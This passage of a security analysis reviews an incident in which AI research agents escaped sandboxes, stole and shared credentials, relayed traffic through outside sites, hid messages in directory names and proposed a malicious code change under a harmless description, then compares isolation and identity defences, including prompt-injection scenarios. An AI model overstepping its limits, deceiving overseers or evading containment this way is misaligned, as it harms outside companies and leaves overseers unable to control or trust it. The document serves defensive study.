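|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover the right agents? | Trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the actions that wrote them | Agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages |
| How complete were the transcripts? | The same tracing | They held slightly over 90% of the agents' message-board activity |
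| When did each action happen? | Compare estimated times with 20 exact times from OpenAI | METR judged the estimates reasonably accurate |
| Which transcripts contained false output? | Search all of them with an AI classifier | It found 96 but missed some known cases |

A sample of 100 messages can't support a much stronger claim about coverage. Even if METR had traced all 100, the true share of traceable messages could have been as low as 97%, because at that share all 100 would still be traceable about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

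METR had to estimate times because the transcripts recorded only roughly when each agent started and stopped. Without a time for each action, investigators can't easily match an agent's command to a line in another company's log. A timestamp adds a few bytes to each entry.

The classifier's misses are more worrying. It overlooked false output from the agent that founded the main message board. METR expects the true number of altered transcripts to be somewhat higher than 96, and more careful tampering would have been harder to find.

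The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. This was too much for METR's three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

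The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have caught one. A model from a different developer would have been a more independent analyst.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse its logs and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, which had no such filter. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not leave the company. A company that expects to investigate an agent should choose and test such a model in advance.

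OpenAI reports that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, assessed it itself, and did not report a false-alarm rate. An early alert also helps only if somebody stops the test, and nobody did on 27 June.

### Logging duties in the European Union

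The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

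An agent that only enters invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the duty would not apply to it. The Act also largely excludes testing before a system goes on the market, so it would probably not have required logs of OpenAI's July tests. Its logging articles do not require hash chains or storage outside the agent's reach. Otsuka and colleagues add that the Act does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Even a perfect log could therefore prove that Priya's agent exceeded its mandate without settling who was liable.

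Six months may also be too short. About nine months passed between SolarWinds' first infected updates and FireEye's disclosure, so a customer that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the record of the first infected installation.

### Full records and privacy

The log entry for one draft shows what Priya was working on at 10:01 on a Monday. A year of entries would show how quickly she works and when she takes breaks. The log is worth stealing because it holds this information along with stored emails that contain suppliers' bank details and a transcript of the agent's reasoning, which may include anything the agent has read.

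Storing hashes in place of personal data gives limited protection, because a thief can sometimes guess the original values. An amount below $5,000 has only 500,000 possible values, counted in cents, so a thief could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. The logger can prevent this by adding a long random number to each value before hashing it and storing that number elsewhere. If the company later has to erase a supplier's data, it deletes the original text and the random number. No one can then recover the data from the hash, and the chain stays valid because the entry has not changed.

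But if the company erases the email, an investigator can't find the hidden paragraph that changed the amount. The company could keep the entries for several years and the emails and reasoning for a shorter time, and require two people's approval to open them. It would still have to choose the shorter period without knowing how long an intrusion might go unnoticed.

Commercial secrecy limits records in a similar way. OpenAI let METR read the agents' reasoning unredacted, and METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the published version, so outside readers have to rely on METR's paraphrases for some of the rest.

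## Isolation and agent identity after the July intrusion

In August 2026 OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each published advice on limiting agents before they act, whereas logs help only afterward. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, which restricts the systems an agent can connect to, while NIST relies mainly on identity, which restricts the systems that will accept the agent's requests.

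Every arrow in the reach graph needs a network path, which isolation removes. Agent identity replaces shared credentials with narrow ones, so it removes only the arrows that depended on a credential. Agent identity would not have stopped the malicious datasets that ran code on Hugging Face's workers, because any registered user could upload one.

### OpenAI's new research environment

Before July, OpenAI ran each agent in a container and controlled its network access separately. Agents got software from Artifactory, the package server, and some could read web pages through a service called WebCache. OpenAI writes that these controls balanced security and usefulness given how it understood the threat at the time.

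The new design requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an agent out. But a virtual machine does not block a route like the one an agent used on 9 July. Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their container that day, and one of them then reached the internet through Artifactory.

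OpenAI is also restricting these workloads' network access at two separate layers, the sandbox and the cluster. An agent that takes over its sandbox may be able to rewrite the sandbox's rules, but not the cluster's. Further controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits or opening a new route out.

Both layers still have to let the agent reach the services it needs. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of a flaw that agents find within a year, the package server has a 10% chance, and the three are independent. Agents get out if both layers fail or the server fails:

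P(escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.05²) ≈ 10.2%.

With only one network layer, the total risk would be 14.5%. The second layer lowers it, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the server. Cutting the server's risk to 1% would reduce the total to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the most valuable part of the redesign is the work on shared services, which OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing.

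On 26 May, agents with access to WebCache found six Hugging Face users' publicly readable tokens and used one to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. Five minutes later, they sent a Google search through it. Being able to read and write on one outside site had let them reach others. Under the new rules, high-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only for workflows that need it. If the cache returns stored copies and never contacts the outside site, an agent can't build a relay through it. OpenAI allows live fetching for other research workloads case by case, so the risk of relays remains for those workloads.

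On 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Much of this work was still under way when OpenAI described it in August, and OpenAI gave the intended effect of the network changes but no test results. It did give a preliminary figure for a separate measure. Running its agents with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. About 700 agents joined the July attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and it took only one agent to find the 14 users' tokens and post them for all the others.

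### NIST's case against shared credentials

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo published on 27 August 2026, draws on talks with companies and public comments on NIST's February concept paper, not on the July intrusion. It argues that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades correcting.

The first mistake is giving an agent somebody else's credential, as in the example of Priya's ledger password. This destroys non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction so they can't later deny it. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Inside a company, SPIFFE and OAuth can already do much of this. It is harder for a shop or bank dealing with a customer's agent, because the business doesn't control the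 agent's identity and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

Separate credentials can still carry too much permission. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a program request permission for one particular operation. The invoice agent could request permission to create one draft of up to $2,000 for Northgate Paper, whereas an ordinary scope would let it create any draft. Because thieves might copy tokens, the post recommends giving them short lifetimes and binding them to a key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) followed the post with final guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers.

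The post is sceptical of human approval as a remedy. Attackers already send people login prompts repeatedly until they approve one by mistake, and an agent that asks for permission too often trains its user to click "allow" in the same way. An agent could also ask for the user's password and then impersonate the user, because the Model Context Protocol lets agents request more information from users in the middle of a task. The protocol's documentation warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

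NIST also concedes that identity controls have a limit, because even an agent with tightly restricted permissions may gain more by exploiting a flaw or finding a forgotten credential. It therefore suggests a sandbox for agents that run on a user's own computer.

### The ten design tenets

NIST turned this criticism into requirements on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the ten tenets do together. They fall into four groups, and July offers an example of what each is meant to prevent:

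| What the tenets require | How the invoice company could comply | What happened in July without it |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct identity for each agent, traceable to whoever launched it | A workload identity for the agent and a token that also names Priya | Agents shared stolen tokens, so Hugging Face's logs could not tell them apart |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access, with a person involved when the stakes rise | A token for drafts that expires at 10:05, and a person who approves payments | One connector credential gave agents administrator-level access to a whole cluster |
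| Permission kept separate from what the agent decides to try | Rules in the ledger that the agent can't edit | Agents became administrators of the package server that stood between them and the internet |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | A hash-chained log on a machine the agent can't write to | The message board's history sat on a server that agents had controlled |

NIST expects companies to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, where it runs, and the data and tools it can use. It also expects the tenets to work together. For example, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request, which rules out a language model making the final decision. According to Biometric Update, NIST's position on safety training and filters is that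 "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST admits that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. For example, a company can give an agent a SPIFFE identity today, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegations. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in its laboratory with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with example designs. The concept paper behind the project drew more than 600 responses, which shows strong interest but does not show how well the tenets work.

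### Trust in the services an agent needs

OpenAI and NIST mostly agree, and both want an agent's limits kept where the agent can't change them. OpenAI lists isolation, least privilege and strong authentication as fundamentals, and NIST recommends sandboxes.

Isolation and agent identity differ in how much they rely on the services an agent has to use. In an identity system, the service that receives a token checks it and refuses requests outside the token's scope. Artifactory failed at this on 26 June, when it exchanged a forged token for a valid one, and it would have done the same every time. OpenAI now assumes that agents could take over any single workload, service or machine, and wants other controls to hold if that happens.

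This caution seems right for agents as capable as those in the July tests, which found several previously unknown flaws in one product within weeks. It is less clearly right for a company whose agent reads invoices, though an attacker who already knew of a flaw could put instructions for exploiting it in an email the agent reads.

Isolation prevents some useful work, and in May it also seems to have provoked attacks. On 8 May a training task asked one of OpenAI's agents to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI had not intended it to be. The agent kept trying and attempted, without success, to make Artifactory fetch the files. Four days later another blocked agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, which started the message board.

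The pattern continued in July. OpenAI found that 93% of the ExploitGym tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198, out of 898, that no model had solved. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that a model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Those tasks were unsolved for reasons other than isolation, so the figure measures how agents react to impossible work in general. It is still relevant to isolation because closing a network route without checking which tasks need it makes more tasks impossible. A company that restricts an agent's network access should also give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a task.

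Removing the invoice agent's package mirror would probably create little extra work. If 1,000 invoices arrive each month and 2% need an unfamiliar file reader, a person would have to process 20 of them. At ten minutes each, that takes three hours and twenty minutes a month. A research agent that installs new software several times an hour would lose most of its usefulness without the mirror.

### The invoice agent and a flawed package mirror

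Suppose the company's package mirror has a flaw like Artifactory's that lets any caller make it fetch any address they choose. An attacker injects a paragraph into a supplier's email telling the invoice agent how to exploit the flaw.

Under an isolation-first design, the company runs the agent in a virtual machine, allows it to connect only to its four systems, and allows the mirror to connect only to public package registries. Under an identity-first design, the company leaves the network unchanged but gives the agent and the mirror separate identities with short-lived tokens and narrow permissions.

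| What the agent tries | Isolation first | Identity first |
|---|---|---|
| Send invoice data to a stranger's website through the mirror | Fails, because the mirror can't connect to the site | Succeeds, though the mirror's log names the agent |
| Take over the mirror and attack other systems from it | Can contact only the registries | Can contact payroll and the ledger, but both refuse the mirror's identity |
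| Call payroll with the old finance key | Fails, because no path exists | Fails, because the company has cancelled the key |
| Replace a package that the ledger's machine will install | Succeeds unless that machine checks signatures | Succeeds unless that machine checks signatures |
| Email the invoices to a stranger | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the agent's permission limits recipients |

Isolation protects better against the mirror's flaw, because the agent is allowed to make requests to the mirror and an identity check would let them through. Identity checks are more useful once an agent has found an unintended path. But if payroll also had a flaw, an agent on the mirror might get in without a credential, and only the lack of a network path between them would have protected payroll.

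Identity is also better suited to the last row, because a permission can name the recipient and a network rule can't.

### Seven layers on Kubernetes

A company can use both approaches, and a design published in October shows how the parts might fit. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes an architecture for agents that manage software on Kubernetes. He starts by granting the attacker the agent, meaning that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every tool call and every argument. Seven layers then have to contain the damage. His agents restart services and read logs, but the same layers would suit the invoice agent:

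| Layer | What it does | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Gives each agent its own account and adds the user's delegated authority | The ledger sees both the agent and Priya |
| Rules at the receiving system | Refuse forbidden changes whatever route the request took | The ledger rejects payment approvals |
| Isolated execution | Runs generated code behind a separate kernel, without credentials | A script from an email finds no key to steal |
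| Network | Blocks every outbound connection that is not on a list | The agent can't contact payroll |
| Tool gateway | Checks each tool call and its arguments | The gateway refuses a draft for the wrong supplier |
| Data and secrets | Keeps keys in the tool servers and out of the model's text | An injection can't make the agent reveal a key it has never seen |
| Detection | Watches for unusual behaviour and can shut the agent off | A burst of refused calls alerts the staff |

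In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker writes a line into a program's log telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by shutting down the checkout service. An agent with no access to the cluster's controls reads the log and passes a summary to the planning agent. If the planning agent still asks to reduce the service to zero copies, the gateway blocks the request. If a misconfigured gateway lets it through, Kubernetes blocks it under a similar rule.

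The sample code does not fully provide that second refusal, because its rule applies only to requests from accounts in the agents' own namespace, a named division of the cluster. In the full design, agents can't contact Kubernetes directly. Tool servers in a different namespace make the requests for them, so the rule would not apply. Podala Narasimha's list of components does call for rules that cover the tools' accounts, but a company that copied only the sample would have one of the two checks it expected. He lists inconsistent policies among the remaining risks, and the mismatch between his sample and his full design is an example.

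The sample network rule also has a gap, because it limits the agent's connections to a short list but lets the agent look up any domain name. The cluster's name server would normally forward an unfamiliar name to the outside server responsible for it, so an agent could leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they wrote messages into directory names. Allowing lookups only for names on the list would close the gap.

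Isolation and identity controls depend on each other, so they look less like alternatives. Podala Narasimha argues that staff can stop an agent by revoking its identity, even if its program keeps running, because every action has to pass through the gateway. This works only while the network rules prevent the agent from bypassing the gateway. At OpenAI, removing the shared Artifactory credential did not contain the agents.

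The gateway is also in much the same position as Artifactory was, because every agent must be able to contact it and it can contact every tool. Podala Narasimha trusts the gateway and the policy software, while OpenAI's redesign is meant to survive the loss of any one service. His rules at the receiving system are the best answer to this problem, because they still apply if agents take over the gateway, as long as somebody has written them for the accounts the tools use.

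Where a company runs its agents affects how much of this it must build. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's Kubernetes service offers both managed sandboxes with their own kernel layer and network rules based on site names. Amazon's offered neither when he wrote, so its customers had to install and maintain the software themselves. He also reports that Microsoft warns its name-based filtering may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second for each group of containers.

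### Tests of the two approaches

Podala Narasimha evaluated his architecture by reasoning through four attacks and listing which layers address each of ten threats. He lists at least two layers for every threat. He acknowledges that he reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. As the sample rule shows, counting layers can mislead, because the table counts a layer even if it ignores the relevant request.

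The July intrusion provides harder evidence for some individual measures, because the agents were trying to get through and nobody had designed the attacks to suit the defences:

| Measure | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking direct outbound connections | Stopped an agent that had full control of its virtual machine, until it used the package server | OpenAI's record of July |
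| Narrow permissions on a machine's credential | Stopped an agent from reading a cluster's secrets, though others got round the limit | Records of the July intrusion |
| Rules on tool calls | Reduced attack success in benchmarks | The developers of Progent and aiAuthZ |
| SPIRE's workload identity | Analysts ranked its risks by judgement, without attacking it | Cappos and colleagues |
| OpenAI's combined redesign | A description of what it should achieve | OpenAI |
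| NIST's ten tenets | Demonstrations planned | NIST |
| The Kubernetes architecture | Reasoning about four attacks | Its author |

The evidence from the July intrusion slightly favours isolation over separate agent identities. This is partly because OpenAI had outbound controls that could be tested but had not given each research agent its own identity, so nobody can tell from the intrusion how far separate identities would have slowed the agents down.

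Podala Narasimha proposes adapting AgentDojo's tasks to Kubernetes to get measurements. A test that more closely resembled the July intrusion would give an outside team full control of an agent and an exploitable flaw in the package mirror, then count the systems the team could reach. Testing seven layers this way would take eight runs, one with every layer on and seven with a different layer switched off each time. The results would show which layers the others could replace.
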